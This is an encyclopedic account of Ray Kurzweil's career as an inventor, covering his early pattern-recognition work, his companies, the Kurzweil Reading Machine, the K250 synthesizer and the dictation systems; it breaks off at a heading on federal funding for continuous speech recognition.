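# Ray Kurzweil's career: from MIT and reading machines to Google

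## Early work, MIT and the career in outline

Ray Kurzweil, born in Queens, New York, in 1948, is an American inventor, company founder and writer. From the 1970s on, he built and sold machines that read print aloud, imitate a grand piano or take dictation, and in 2012 he joined Google to work on language. The wider public knows him for his forecasts. He predicts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have merged with far more capable machines, an event he calls the Singularity.

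Kurzweil began forecasting technology so that he could time his inventions. In a 2002 interview, Invention & Technology's *Inventing Is a Lot Like Surfing*, he said that most projects fail because they arrive too early or too late, even when the device works. An inventor therefore has to guess what computers will be like three or five years later. The inventions also serve as his credentials, and interviewers tend to list them before discussing his forecasts for 2029. How well they support those forecasts depends on what he built and what became of it.

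### Pattern recognition

Nearly everything Kurzweil sold relies on pattern recognition, which means getting a machine to assign varied inputs (shapes, sounds, sentences) to the right category. The obvious way for a program to tell a printed capital A from a capital H is to compare the scanned letter with a stored picture of each and choose the closer match. This works as long as every page comes from the same typewriter. If the A is bold or slanted, many of its dots no longer line up with the stored A, and the H may match better.

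The other method is to look for properties that stay the same across typefaces. An A encloses a patch of white above its crossbar, and an H encloses none. A program that counts enclosed patches will identify both letters correctly in almost any ordinary type, including type its makers never tried. It will still misread an A if the ink has broken at the top, because the patch is then open and the count is zero. A working system therefore checks several properties at once, so that the intact ones can override a damaged one.

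Kurzweil described his software for reading print in *profile + interview with Ray Kurzweil* (2016), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. Earlier programs for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of print into letters a computer can process, could handle only a single typeface with fixed spacing. His team's program picked out "the abstract invariant features of letters" and coped with letters that touched or were broken.

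He also makes a much larger claim for pattern recognition. In a press release, *Kurzweil Inducted into National Inventors Hall of Fame*, he said that "the foundation of human intelligence is not logical thinking, but pattern recognition." If he is right, progress in reading letters and transcribing speech is progress toward human-level AI, and his work placed him well to observe it. But if reasoning is different from pattern recognition, even a very good reading machine is weak evidence about when computers will think.

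### The composing program of 1965

Kurzweil started working with computers at 12, in 1960. He told Michaels (2000), in *An interview with Ray Kurzweil*, that he built a computer-like device for a school science fair out of telephone relays from the shops on Canal Street in New York. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes, and a few of them wired together can carry out simple logic. A summer job at a research institute gave him access to a full computer, an IBM 1620. He was assigned to do four-way analysis of variance, a statistical method that splits the variation in a set of results among four factors. The institute did this by hand, with electromechanical calculators that took three or four minutes to compute one square root. Kurzweil got tired of this and wrote a Fortran program to do the work, which IBM distributed to other users of the 1620.

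Kurzweil did his first pattern recognition project when he was 14 or 15. He fed a computer the melodies of one composer. He said in Making Music's *The synthesizer genius* (2012) that the program built a model of the composer's types of patterns and wrote new melodies with similar ones. The new melodies sounded to him like the work of the composer's student or, as he said in an interview for Academy of Achievement's *Ray Kurzweil*, like "a third-rate Mozart."

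How the program did this is less clear. One simple way would be to count how often each note follows each other note in the originals, then draw new notes in the same proportions. Kurzweil did not explain in any of these interviews whether his program counted notes, longer phrases or something else, and the writer at CDM, a music-technology site, found it hard to tell from the surviving television clip. The verdict on the music also comes from Kurzweil himself.

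On 15 February 1965, three days after his seventeenth birthday, Kurzweil appeared on "I've Got a Secret," a CBS game show on which a panel tried to guess an unusual fact about a guest. He played a short piano piece and whispered to the host, Steve Allen, that it had been composed by a computer he had built himself. The comedian Henry Morgan guessed the secret, and Kurzweil received $200. His computer project also won first prize in electronics and communications at the International Science Fair. It made him one of the 40 winners of the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national contest for high-school students, and he met President Lyndon Johnson in Washington.

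### Minsky, Rosenblatt and MIT

While still at school, Kurzweil wrote to Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who invited him to visit. He also visited Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. The two men had rival ideas about how to build an intelligent machine.

Rosenblatt worked on perceptrons, an early form of neural network. A perceptron takes a list of numbers, for example the dark and light spots of an image, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the sum passes a threshold θ:

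w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

The machine learns its weights from labelled examples instead of having a programmer work them out. It starts with arbitrary weights, and after each wrong answer a fixed procedure shifts them slightly in the direction that would have made the answer right. Whatever the machine has learned about the letter A is stored in the weights.

Minsky had done early work of this kind himself. By the early 1960s, though, he belonged to what Kurzweil called the traditional school of AI, whose members programmed computers to reason with symbols and explicit rules. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the mathematical limits of Rosenblatt's devices, and research on them suffered. For example, no choice of weights lets a single perceptron answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and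 the answer must be "no", so θ cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on. Networks with more than one layer can do this task easily.

Kurzweil remembered that Minsky and Rosenblatt both took an interest in his projects and did not mind that he was in high school. His first commercial recognizer read letters, the sort of perceptual task Rosenblatt had in mind, but it used what ACM describes as a set of rules, which is closer to Minsky's way of working.

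Kurzweil chose MIT partly because of Minsky, according to the Lemelson-MIT Program's *Raymond Kurzweil*. When he arrived in 1965, students and professors all shared one IBM 7094 with about a sixth of a megabyte of memory. Within a year and a half he had taken all eight or nine computer courses MIT offered. He then turned to literature, studying with the playwright Lillian Hellman. In 1970 he received a bachelor's degree in computer science and literature (some accounts have "creative writing"). His *Curriculum Vitae* lists only honorary degrees after that, so the "Dr." that sometimes precedes his name is honorary.

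He started his first business as a sophomore. The Select College Consulting Program, or SELECT, matched high-school students with colleges. An applicant filled in a 300-question survey, and the computer compared the answers with two million facts about 3,000 colleges. According to the Academy of Achievement, only one computer in New England had enough memory to run it. The descriptions suggest that SELECT was a very large table searched by questionnaire, though Kurzweil calls it an expert system in his CV, a term for programs that encode a specialist's judgment as rules.

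The publisher Harcourt, Brace & World bought SELECT for $100,000 plus royalties, enough to pay Kurzweil's way through MIT. The company history *Kurzweil Technologies, Inc* dates the sale to 1967, while the Academy of Achievement says Kurzweil was 20, an age he reached in February 1968.

### The companies

After MIT, Kurzweil started a series of companies, each around a single recognition problem. He would bring a product to market and later sell the company to a larger firm, often staying on as a consultant. Aaron Kleiner, a fellow student, co-founded eight of the companies with him.

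| Company | Founded | Main product | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | by 1967 | College matching | Harcourt, Brace & World, 1967 or 1968 | $100,000 plus royalties |
| Kurzweil Computer Products | 1974 | OCR for any ordinary typeface; reading machine for blind people | Xerox, 1980 | $6 million |
| Kurzweil Music Systems | 1982 | Kurzweil 250 synthesizer | Young Chang (Korea), 1990 | $3 million plus six years of royalties |
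| Kurzweil Applied Intelligence | 1982 | Dictation by speech | Lernout & Hauspie (Belgium), 1997 | $53 million |
| Kurzweil Technologies | 1995 | Parent firm for later ventures | – | – |
| Kurzweil Educational Systems | 1996 | Reading software for people with reading disabilities or poor sight | Lernout & Hauspie, 1998 | $20 million |
| Medical Learning Company | 1997 | Simulated patients for training doctors (joint venture) | – | – |
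| FAT KAT | 1999 | Software for stock-market decisions | – | – |

The four sales from 1980 to 1998 totaled $82 million before royalties, nearly two thirds of it from the dictation company. Most of Kurzweil's reputation as an inventor rests on the reading machine, but the company that owned it sold for $6 million. These prices were for whole businesses or their assets, and Kurzweil's own share was smaller. The dictation company, for instance, had taken investment from Xerox and Wang Laboratories and had sold stock to the public in 1993.

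Lernout & Hauspie bought the educational company in September 1998, according to its product manager (Bradburn, in *Speech Technology in Education*), and then fell into scandal and bankruptcy. By November 2001 the managers of the reading business had bought it back, as the blogger dw (2001) reported with relief in *Reading Machines Back in Business*.

### Honours

Kurzweil received his main honours for things he built, not for his forecasts. Some of the texts accompanying these honours repeat his claims to have been "first" with a technology, and other engineers dispute several of those claims.

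In 1978 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Kurzweil its Grace Murray Hopper Award for the reading machine. The award goes to a computer professional aged 35 or under for a technical or service contribution, and Kurzweil turned 30 that year.

Kurzweil was one of five laureates of the 1999 National Medal of Technology, the highest honour for technology in the United States. Another was Robert Taylor, honoured for his part in computer networks and the personal computer. The president awards the medal after an independent committee of experts weighs candidates from an open national call, according to *The 1999 National Medal of Technology* (2000). Bill Clinton presented the 1999 medals on 14 March 2000. Kurzweil's official citation, in USPTO's *1999 Laureates*, is for achievements in computer science "such as voice recognition," which have "enriched the lives of disabled persons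 and all Americans." Voice recognition is the only technology it names, although accounts of his life usually connect the medal with technology for disabled people in general.

Kurzweil's $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize was announced in April 2001, although both the CV and the company history list it under 2000. MIT News' *Lemelson-MIT awards go to inventors of magnetic resonance imager, synthesizer* called the prize the world's largest single award for invention. It credits Kurzweil above all with the reading machine, then with the synthesizer and large-vocabulary speech recognition. Stevie Wonder, who helped nominate him, spoke of a machine that had changed his life. Wonder knew the products well but was not a disinterested judge of them, since he was the reading machine's first owner and had been musical adviser to Kurzweil's synthesizer company.

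In 2001, the National Academy of Engineering elected Kurzweil a member for applying technology to communication between people and machines. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2009. In 2015, the Recording Academy gave him a Technical Grammy for the Kurzweil 250.

Kurzweil entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2002. Its entry, *Raymond Kurzweil*, honours his 1976 reading machine under the heading of optical character recognition, but the patent it lists, number 6,199,042, covers something else. He applied for that patent in June 1998 and received it in March 2001.

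The patent *Reading system* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes software for a personal computer with a scanner and a monitor. The program highlights a scanned page one word at a time while a person reads the words into a microphone. It stores the recording with each word's position on the page, and can later play the voice back in step with the highlighting. The recorded voice is meant to sound more pleasant than synthetic speech. Kurzweil describes reading machines in the patent as an aid for people with learning disabilities, and treats character recognition as a conventional technique. The 1976 machine, by contrast, spoke in a synthetic voice and was used by blind people, who would not have benefited from highlighting.

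The Hall of Fame therefore honours one invention but cites the patent for another, made more than twenty years later. The partial list of fourteen patents in Kurzweil's CV doesn't include a better match, and the lowest-numbered is for another highlighting system. He told Invention & Technology that he protected his inventions with a mixture of patents, copyrights and trade secrets, which may be why neither the Hall of Fame nor the CV lists a patent from the 1970s.

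## The Kurzweil Reading Machine

Kurzweil founded Kurzweil Computer Products in 1974 to write an OCR program that could read any ordinary typeface, an ability he called "omni-font." By his own account, the program worked by the end of that year, but he had no use for it, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Kurzweil, 1999) he called it "a solution in search of a problem." He found a use for it on a plane, when a blind man in the next seat told him that his only real handicap was that he couldn't read ordinary print.

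Only about 350 of the roughly 40,000 books published each year appeared in Braille, according to The New York Times' *New library device reads to the blind* (1978). Inventors had been trying for decades to give blind people direct access to the rest. The Optophone, a British device of 1912, shone five spots of light on a line of type and assigned a musical note to each, so that every letter produced its own short run of chords. Most users read fewer than five words a minute even after much practice, though one exceptional woman reached 60, according to Shankweiler and Fowler's *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*.

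She was probably close to the limit. Haskins Laboratories, a small non-profit institute, worked on reading machines from 1944, for many years with money from the Veterans Administration (VA). In *Evolution of Reading Machines for the Blind*, its researchers Cooper, Gaitenby and Nye estimated that a listener can follow only five or six separate letter sounds a second, or about one English word. People talk two or three times as fast. To match speech, a machine had to identify the letters itself and then say whole words.

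### From page to voice

The user put a page on a glass plate and pressed a button, and a fine beam of light swept across the print. The sensor was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a chip whose rows of tiny cells build up electric charge in proportion to the light falling on them. White paper reflects much more light than black ink, so it produces a much larger charge. A cut-off between the two levels turns every dot on the page into a 1 or a 0.

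A whole page of such dots was far too much for the computer. At 200 dots per inch, for example, a letter-size page has 1,700 × 2,200 dots, or 3.74 million, which take up about 467,000 bytes at eight dots to the byte. The original machine had 64,000 bytes of memory, according to AccessWorld's *The Man and the Machine*, though one man who tested it remembered only 48 kilobytes. The program also needed some of that memory. But a strip of the page a sixth of an inch high, enough for one line of typing, takes only about 7,000 bytes, and the 70 or so letters in it take only about 70 bytes. So a computer of this size has to work through the page a line or so at a time, keeping the letters and discarding the image.

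The simplest way to find a line of text is to count the black dots in each row of the image. Rows with none are the white gaps between lines. Counting the dots in each column within a line finds the gaps between letters. This fails when two letters touch, because no empty column separates them, or when a letter has broken in two. The program then has to try different cuts and see which leave recognizable letters.

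According to the New York Times, the machine recognized a letter by measuring its geometric shape. This is difficult because the same letter can have different shapes in different typefaces. In Times Roman, a lowercase g has two closed loops, one above the other, while in Helvetica it has one closed loop and an open tail that curls to the left. A program that counted enclosed patches of white might take them for different letters. Both versions have a closed upper loop and a stroke that drops below the line, but so do p and q, whose lower strokes are straight. A rule for g could therefore require those two features plus either a second loop or a curled tail. Kurzweil's actual rules may have been quite different, but any omni-font program needs alternatives of this kind.

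Next the machine had to turn spelling into sound. The New York Times reported that it used 1,000 pronunciation rules and 2,000 exceptions. One rule might give a vowel its long sound when a single consonant and a final e follow it. That works for "ride" but not for "give," which has to go on the list of exceptions. Storing the pronunciation of every word would have been more reliable, and Haskins did this on a laboratory computer with a dictionary of more than 150,000 words. But even at ten bytes a word, such a dictionary fills 1.5 million bytes, compared with 20,000 for the 2,000 exceptions.

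The last step was to produce speech. English has about 40 phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish one word from another, but a machine can't just play 40 recordings in the right order, because each sound changes with its neighbours. Listeners recognize a vowel largely by its formants, the frequencies at which the mouth and throat resonate. To say "labs," a synthesizer starts the formants at values typical of l, glides to those of the vowel and then moves towards those of b. Further rules set pitch, length and stress. Haskins had a first set of these rules by the end of 1957, and one of its researchers had programmed a computer to apply a fuller set by 1968. A few years later, Federal Screw Works was selling the Votrax, a compact synthesizer that needed similar input. Kurzweil's machine used a Votrax, according to Cooper and colleagues.

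### Getting it built and sold

By 1975 Kurzweil had a prototype but not the money to perfect it. He showed it to many organizations for blind people and found them friendly, but "words of encouragement don't exactly pay the rent," he recalled in *Raymond Kurzweil, Ph.D*. The exception was the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organization run by blind people. Its president, Kenneth Jernigan, agreed within hours to help. The Federation found the money to buy six preproduction machines, according to its magazine, *Braille Monitor* (2006), and a group of its blind scientists and engineers worked with the company on the design.

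Some of their advice would surprise a sighted designer. They told Kurzweil to leave Braille labels off the controls, since users would soon know the keys by touch. They also asked for a "Nominator" key that made the machine announce what any other key did, and by 1978 there were 33 other keys.

Kurzweil unveiled the machine on 13 January 1976. All three television networks covered it, and on CBS it read out Walter Cronkite's nightly sign-off. The company had only one working machine, which broke down a couple of hours before a live appearance on the *Today* show. The chief engineer took it apart on the floor of the set and reassembled it, but it worked only after he slammed it against a table. Stevie Wonder heard about the broadcasts and came to try the machine. The company rushed to finish its first production unit for him, and he took it away in a taxi.

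The machine's commercial release is better dated to 1978 than to 1976, when Wonder bought his. In March 1978, when the New York Public Library got one, only 15 existed, most of them in hospitals and rehabilitation centers. Kurzweil expected to be making one a week by the summer.

Accounts of the price also differ. The New York Times gave it as $50,000 in 1978, and AccessWorld, looking back in 2004, as $30,000 to $50,000. *Still Scanning after All These Years*, a company profile from the American Foundation for the Blind, mentions about $100,000 for the earliest machine, which was not yet for sale, and $22,000 for the models of the early 1980s. These figures are compatible if the price was falling. Only the $50,000 figure was reported at the time, and the $30,000 price probably dates from the next year or two.

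Few blind people could pay that much, so the machine depended on institutions and public money. Cooper and colleagues describe the company's "vigorous effort" to combine federal and private support for its development, and the VA later issued some machines.

### How well it read

Frank Perino, a blind man who hoped to practise law, was one of the first people to use the library's machine. He learned to operate it in a few minutes and listened to "Paul Revere's Ride," a poem he had never read. The voice was "kind of hard to understand," he told The New York Times. It stretched some vowels, stressed the wrong syllables and seemed to him to have a Swedish or possibly German accent. But he thought he would soon be using the machine for legal research.

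James Gashel of the Federation gave the warmest praise in the same article, saying the machine could read all 40,000 of the year's new books. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had brought Kurzweil and Jernigan together and was training the library's staff. AFB's profile, though friendly to the company, describes a machine the size of a washing machine that read "slowly, very slowly" and whose accuracy "was not stellar."

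None of them gave an error rate, but even a low one would have been a nuisance. If a program gets 99 letters in 100 right, it reads a five-letter word correctly about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵), so about one word in 20 contains a mistake. A sighted reader can easily correct a misprint, but someone listening to a synthetic voice first has to work out whether the mistake lies in the letters, the pronunciation or their own hearing.

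Researchers at Haskins had measured how much a synthetic voice alone impaired comprehension. They played single words to 30 sighted students, who picked each one from six printed choices. The students got 92.5 percent right with synthetic speech and 97.3 percent with a human voice. Another group wrote down grammatical but meaningless sentences, where context could not help, and got about 22 percent of the synthetic words and 5 percent of the natural ones wrong. In a later test with long passages, listeners to synthetic speech needed extra time to answer questions, and that extra time grew with the difficulty of the text. Haskins used its own synthesizer, so the results do not carry over exactly to Kurzweil's machine, but they suggest that a poem was an easier test than Perino's law books would be.

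Harvey Lauer, who tested and taught reading machines for the VA at Hines, Illinois, and wrote about them for AFB, gave the harshest verdict. He considered the computer in the early Kurzweil machine "too small to do the job well." He wrote that the VA issued some of the machines over his and his colleagues' objections, and that few people used them productively. He dated the first useful automatic reading machines to 1989, when Kurzweil's company and a competitor, Arkenstone, both produced one. Lauer had a stake in the matter because he had championed a rival device that turned letter shapes into tones. But he never recommended that device for wide use either, and he praised Kurzweil's later machines.

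Librarians viewed the machine more favourably. Cotter and McCarty (1983), in *Technology for the Handicapped*, listed several limitations but thought the machine's service far outweighed them. They and Lauer may both be right, because a library could share one machine among many patrons and have staff on hand when it went wrong, while a veteran at home had to manage alone.

The main alternative to the Kurzweil machine was the Optacon, which turned print into touch. The user moved a small camera along a line of type with one hand and felt the shape of each letter on a set of vibrating reeds. Few people could read more than 60 words a minute this way, and learning took a long time. Yet its makers had sold more than 12,000 by 1990, while the Kurzweil machine had sold just over 4,000 by the mid-1990s, according to a Virginia Tech dissertation, *Reading machines for the blind* (1995). The Optacon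 had reached the market several years earlier. It was also used for tasks the Kurzweil machine did badly. Lauer noted that people used it to read their mail and check their own printing, and that even much later OCR machines could handle most books but not most mail.

### The claims to be first

The National Federation of the Blind has credited Kurzweil with the first omni-font OCR, the first CCD flatbed scanner, the first text-to-speech synthesizer and the first print-to-speech reading machine for blind people. Kurzweil makes much the same claims, though some are stronger than others.

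Kurzweil wrote that the OCR programs of 1974 could handle only one or two special type styles. That was true of most commercial machines, which cost around $50,000 and read typefaces designed for them. But Cooper and colleagues describe a few readers from the early 1970s that could handle many typefaces. These were built for military intelligence, publishing and information retrieval, and cost about ten times as much. Haskins could have rented one, but could not justify the expense for an experiment. Kurzweil may still have been the first to build a machine that could read any typeface, rather than just many. His clearer achievement was making such machines cheap enough for libraries.

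The scanner claim is harder to fault. The CCD was only a few years old when Kurzweil used it, and none of the earlier reading machines described here had one, although the Optophone already scanned the lines of a book from below as it lay face down on a glass plate.

The claim to the first text-to-speech synthesizer is wrong as stated. Bell Labs researchers demonstrated a computer that spoke from phonetic symbols in 1961. In the early 1970s, Haskins Laboratories converted ordinary spelling to speech, and Jonathan Allen's group at MIT was working on a system that broke words into roots, prefixes and suffixes and assembled the pronunciation from those. Kurzweil's company also bought its synthesizer from another firm. Its own contribution may have been the set of spelling rules and the work of fitting them into a very small computer.

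Samuel Mason of MIT presented an experimental complete reading machine in the MIT Science Reporter film *Reading by Ear* (1966), ten years before Kurzweil's announcement. Lauer mentions a computerized reader of 1971 that spelled words out letter by letter. The closest forerunner was the Haskins prototype, which scanned a typed page, looked up each word in its dictionary, added stress and intonation by rule and recorded the resulting speech on tape. However, it accepted only OCR-A, a typeface made for machines, so a typist had to retype every book first, and an operator supplied any words missing from the dictionary. Kurzweil's machine was the first product that could read the book itself and that a blind person could run alone. This is a substantial claim, though narrower than the one usually made.

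### Blind readers and federal money

The Virginia Tech dissertation examines why Kurzweil and the makers of the Optacon succeeded when Haskins and two other laboratories, all with VA support, did not. It concludes that the successful developers sought out blind readers early and kept revising their designs in response. The Nominator key is one example. Kurzweil's company also employed blind people in research, marketing and sales, as Kurzweil pointed out in *The End of Handicaps, Part 1*.

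Sarah Bell, a humanities scholar, is much more critical. Bell (2023) argues in *Federal Support for the Development of Speech Synthesis Technologies* that the machine was a powerful symbol whose success hid its technical flaws, its need for federal subsidies and the barriers that kept people from using it. She sees it as an example of how "disability can be used as a pretext for funding technology development."

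Kurzweil's own story gives Bell some support, since he had the recognition program before he thought of making it for blind readers. But "pretext" still seems too strong a word for a company that let blind engineers shape the product and went on making reading machines for years. Her claim about the barriers is better supported. Stevie Wonder, the machine's most famous admirer, complained in an interview that such devices were not more accessible to blind people, according to Boston Local TV's *Kurzweil Reading Machine*.

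The dissertation's contrast with Haskins also needs qualifying. In the 1970s, Haskins played two kinds of machine speech to blind veterans, who rejected the speech assembled from recorded words and liked the speech generated by rule. Haskins then concentrated on speech by rule and planned a trial reading service for about 20 blind students, but the federal agency that had approved the project delayed the funding and then cancelled it. So Kurzweil's advantage was partly that he could raise money and bring a product to market, work for which Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that research laboratories rarely have the temperament.

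### Xerox and the later machines

The company also sold the scanner and OCR without the voice for office use, as the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine, which turned paper documents into computer text. Lexis, a legal research service, and Nexis, a news service, used it to build their databases. It is unclear from Kurzweil's account whether an operator first had to teach the machine each new typeface. If so, "omni-font" would be a weaker claim for this machine.

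This business attracted Xerox. Most Xerox products put electronic information onto paper, and Kurzweil wrote that Xerox saw his scanning as a way to get it back into electronic form. Xerox invested in Kurzweil's company in 1978 and bought it in 1980. Xerox later sold a descendant of the original OCR as TextBridge, and it kept developing the reading machine. In 1978 Kurzweil had said that mass production would help bring the machine's price down to between $5,000 and $10,000. The price didn't reach that range until 1992, when the nearly portable Reading Edge came out at just under $6,000.

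When Xerox began to shrink the division, Kurzweil and three colleagues started Kurzweil Educational Systems in January 1996. Personal computers were now powerful enough to do the whole job, so the company could sell software for about $1,000 to people who already had a computer and scanner. The Kurzweil 1000 was for blind users. The Kurzweil 3000, for people with learning disabilities, highlighted the text as it spoke and soon brought in more than half of the company's sales. Blind users tended to prefer a quick and accurate voice, while people with learning disabilities cared more about natural speech, even if it was slower.

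Kurzweil's last major reading machine fitted in a pocket. Earlier handheld scanners had failed because blind users could not move them straight across a page. A digital camera captures the whole page at once, but the software then has to correct for odd angles and poor light. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that a portable reader was four to five years away, and his company began work on one with the National Federation of the Blind, as AFB reported. The Kurzweil–National Federation of the Blind Reader came out in 2006 at $3,495. Kurzweil's forecast was right, and his own work had done much to fulfill it. The device weighed 15 ounces, compared with 80 pounds for the machine in the New York library.

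## Music synthesizers and speech recognition

In 1982, two years after selling the reading-machine business to Xerox, Kurzweil started two more companies. Kurzweil Music Systems set out to make an electronic keyboard that sounded like a real piano, and Kurzweil Applied Intelligence aimed to build a word processor that took dictation. Reviewers admired the keyboard and hospitals bought the dictation systems, but the music company went bankrupt and senior managers at the dictation company committed fraud.

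### Fitting a piano into half a megabyte

The idea for the music company came from Stevie Wonder, who had stayed in touch with Kurzweil since buying his reading machine. In 1982, Wonder showed Kurzweil his new Los Angeles studio and complained that he had to choose between acoustic and electronic instruments. Acoustic instruments sounded rich, but a musician could play only one at a time. Electronic ones let him record a part, correct the wrong notes and add other parts on top, but they sounded thin, "rather like an organ," as Kurzweil put it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil thought he could combine the advantages of both, and Wonder became the company's musical adviser.

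The company showed a prototype of the Kurzweil 250, or K250, at a trade show in June 1983. It shipped the first instruments in the summer of 1984 at about $10,700 each.

The K250 relied on sampling, which means recording real sound as numbers, so that an instrument can play it back at different pitches and loudness. The simplest sampled piano would hold a separate recording for each of its 88 keys. Suppose each recording lasts 10 seconds and contains 50,000 measurements a second, at two bytes each. The piano then needs

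88 × 10 × 50,000 × 2 = 88,000,000 bytes

The K250 had far less than 88 million bytes of memory. In *Kurzweil 250*, a review for Electronics & Music Maker, Ellis (1984) described a circuit board with 60 memory chips of 32 kilobytes each, just under two megabytes for all 30 of the instrument's sounds. The piano took up 512 kilobytes, about 1/168 of 88 million bytes. At the $25 per chip Ellis quoted, the full 88 million would have cost about $67,000.

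Even that would have captured each key at only one loudness. A piano string struck hard sounds brighter as well as louder, so turning down a recording of a loud note does not produce a soft one. Kurzweil estimated that each key could make about 250 distinct sounds lasting 25 seconds each, and that storing them all at compact-disc quality would take over a million chips.

Sharing recordings between keys saved some memory. Playing a recording about 6 percent faster raises it by a semitone, the distance from one key to the next, so one recording can serve several neighbouring keys. Shifting the pitch too far sounds unnatural, partly because the knock of the hammer rises in pitch along with the string. Ellis could hear about 16 groups of keys on the K250. Sixteen recordings of 10 seconds each need 16 million bytes.

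Looping saved more memory. After the hammer strikes, a piano note settles into a fairly steady tone that slowly dies away, so an instrument can store the strike and a short stretch of the tone, then repeat that stretch while turning down the volume. Storing one second of each note instead of ten shrinks the 16 recordings to 1.6 million bytes. Betteridge (1984) explained in *The Contender* that looping can cause a small hiccup at every repeat if the end of the loop doesn't match its beginning. He could not hear the K250's loops over ordinary speakers, but Ellis found them obvious in the strings.

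That still leaves about three times too much data, or more if the K250 held recordings at several levels of loudness, so the company had to compress the recordings. It called its method "contoured sound modeling" and kept the details secret. Robert Moog, the synthesizer pioneer and a consultant to the company, told an interviewer in 1985 that the method was proprietary, but explained that the software removed any information the instrument didn't need to rebuild the sound.

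The K250's specifications suggest that it saved space partly by using floating-point numbers. Each bit in a measurement adds about 6 decibels to the range between the softest and loudest sounds. The K250's converters handled 12 bits, enough for 72 decibels, yet *Kurzweil K250*, Meehan's retrospective for Sound on Sound, gives a range of 105 decibels and "18-bit floating-point resolution." Floating point pairs a short number with a scale factor, so a fading note can keep its detail without 18 bits for every measurement.

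The company analysed each piano note struck at five strengths, according to Betteridge, and the K250 estimated the sounds in between. This response to touch was the K250's main advance over other sampling keyboards. A rival keyboard from 360 Systems already had a well-regarded piano sound made from 17 recordings, but each note sounded the same however hard the player struck the key.

The company advertised all this as artificial intelligence derived from the reading machine. The label fits the estimates of loudness better than the treatment of pitch. Ellis called the way the tone changed with touch "nothing short of stunning," but he also heard the sound jump between groups of keys, as on ordinary sampling keyboards.

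### "You can't tell the difference"

At a trade show in 1984, the company compared the K250 with a nine-foot concert grand piano, playing both through a $40,000 sound system. It reported that listeners generally agreed nobody could tell the two apart, and it adopted "you can't tell the difference" as its motto. Kurzweil later wrote in Kurzweil Music Systems' *Our Story* that tests with pianists had confirmed the likeness. Neither account gives the number of listeners or how often they guessed correctly.

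The sound system also made the test easier for the K250, because listeners heard the grand through loudspeakers too. *Kurzweil Digital Keyboard* (One Two Testing, 1984) predicted that the K250 would lose a blindfold test against a real grand in the same room but win one against a recording of a piano. Ellis took a K250 to a friend's Bösendorfer grand and played Rachmaninoff and Debussy on both. The Bösendorfer won, but Ellis was still in awe of what the company had done with 512 kilobytes and pointed out that the grand cost £25,000. So the motto was roughly true of a piano on a record, which was what most studios needed. Fourteen years later, Meehan, a devoted owner, still preferred the K250's piano to sampled Steinways that filled 128 megabytes.

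Other parts of the instrument were less finished. Ellis thought the trumpet weak and the trombone worse. His K250 had a sequencer, which records and replays what the musician plays, but according to the manual, users could not yet edit their sequences. Owners also had to wait for the option to record their own sounds, which required an Apple Macintosh.

The K250's price limited its sales to studios and successful musicians. In late 1986 the company released the K1000, which reused many of the K250's sounds and cost about $2,000, but by then the company was borrowing heavily. It filed for bankruptcy in April 1990 and sold its main assets to Young Chang, a Korean piano maker. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil mentions the sale but not the bankruptcy. Young Chang released the successful K2000 in 1991, and Kurzweil stayed on as a consultant until 1994. The K250 later earned him his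 Technical Grammy.

### How the dictation systems worked

Kurzweil Applied Intelligence had a harder problem because words in normal speech run together with no silence between them, much as touching letters leave no white space for an OCR program to find. The company's early products avoided this by requiring users to pause after every word, a method called discrete speech recognition.

A new user of the 1985 system first trained it by reading out more than 200 odd words and phrases, such as "oof" and "dragon beast," which between them covered every distinctive sound in English. After that, the pauses told the computer where each word began and ended. One program analysed the sound and looked for words that matched. Other programs, which the company called "experts," predicted which words were likely at that point in the sentence. A standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to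 give each candidate word a score:

score = P(sound | word) × P(word | preceding words)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying the word would produce this sound. The second is the probability of the word given the words before it. Radiologists, for example, use both "ilium," a hip bone, and "ileum," part of the small intestine. They sound the same, so the first factor doesn't help distinguish them. If the chance of "ilium" after "fracture of the left" is 1 in 50 and that of "ileum" is 1 in 100,000, then "ilium" is 2,000 times as likely.

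When the system could not reliably identify a word, it showed a numbered list of alternatives, and the user said the number of the right one. These corrections could make dictation slow. VoiceRAD, a version for radiologists introduced in 1988, got at least 75 percent of words right, according to *Kurzweil Technologies, Inc*. At 75 percent, a 120-word report dictated word by word would need 30 corrections.

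Trigger phrases reduced the work. A radiologist might say "normal chest" and get a paragraph about clear lungs and a normal-sized heart, with blanks to fill in. If 15 spoken items produced the same 120 words, only about four would need correcting. In the company's system for other specialties, saying "cardioversion" (a treatment that restores a normal heartbeat) brought up "Cardioversion was done for..." and a list of possible reasons. Trigger phrases suited medicine because doctors write similar reports all day. Radiologists also avoided the usual wait of several days for a typist to transcribe a tape, by which time they might have forgotten what they had said.

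Vocabularies grew quickly from the 1,000 words of the 1985 system. *Kurzweil Technologies, Inc* gives the 1987 product, VoiceReport, 5,000 words, while the Advanced Technology Program's *Developing Continuous Speech Recognition Technology that Uses Natural Language Processing Commands* gives 20,000. Both figures could be right if the program chose among 5,000 words at a time and kept others in reserve, but that is a guess. In 1993 the company introduced a system that recognized 50,000 words and did not have to be trained on a user's voice. The 1994 Windows version offered 30,000 or 60,000 words, and users could add more.

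*Chief Executive* magazine reported around 1991 that the company had made its first profit only the year before. Analysts thought the market for dictation might reach $20 billion, and IBM and a smaller firm, Dragon Systems, were also competing for it.

### Federal money for continuous speech

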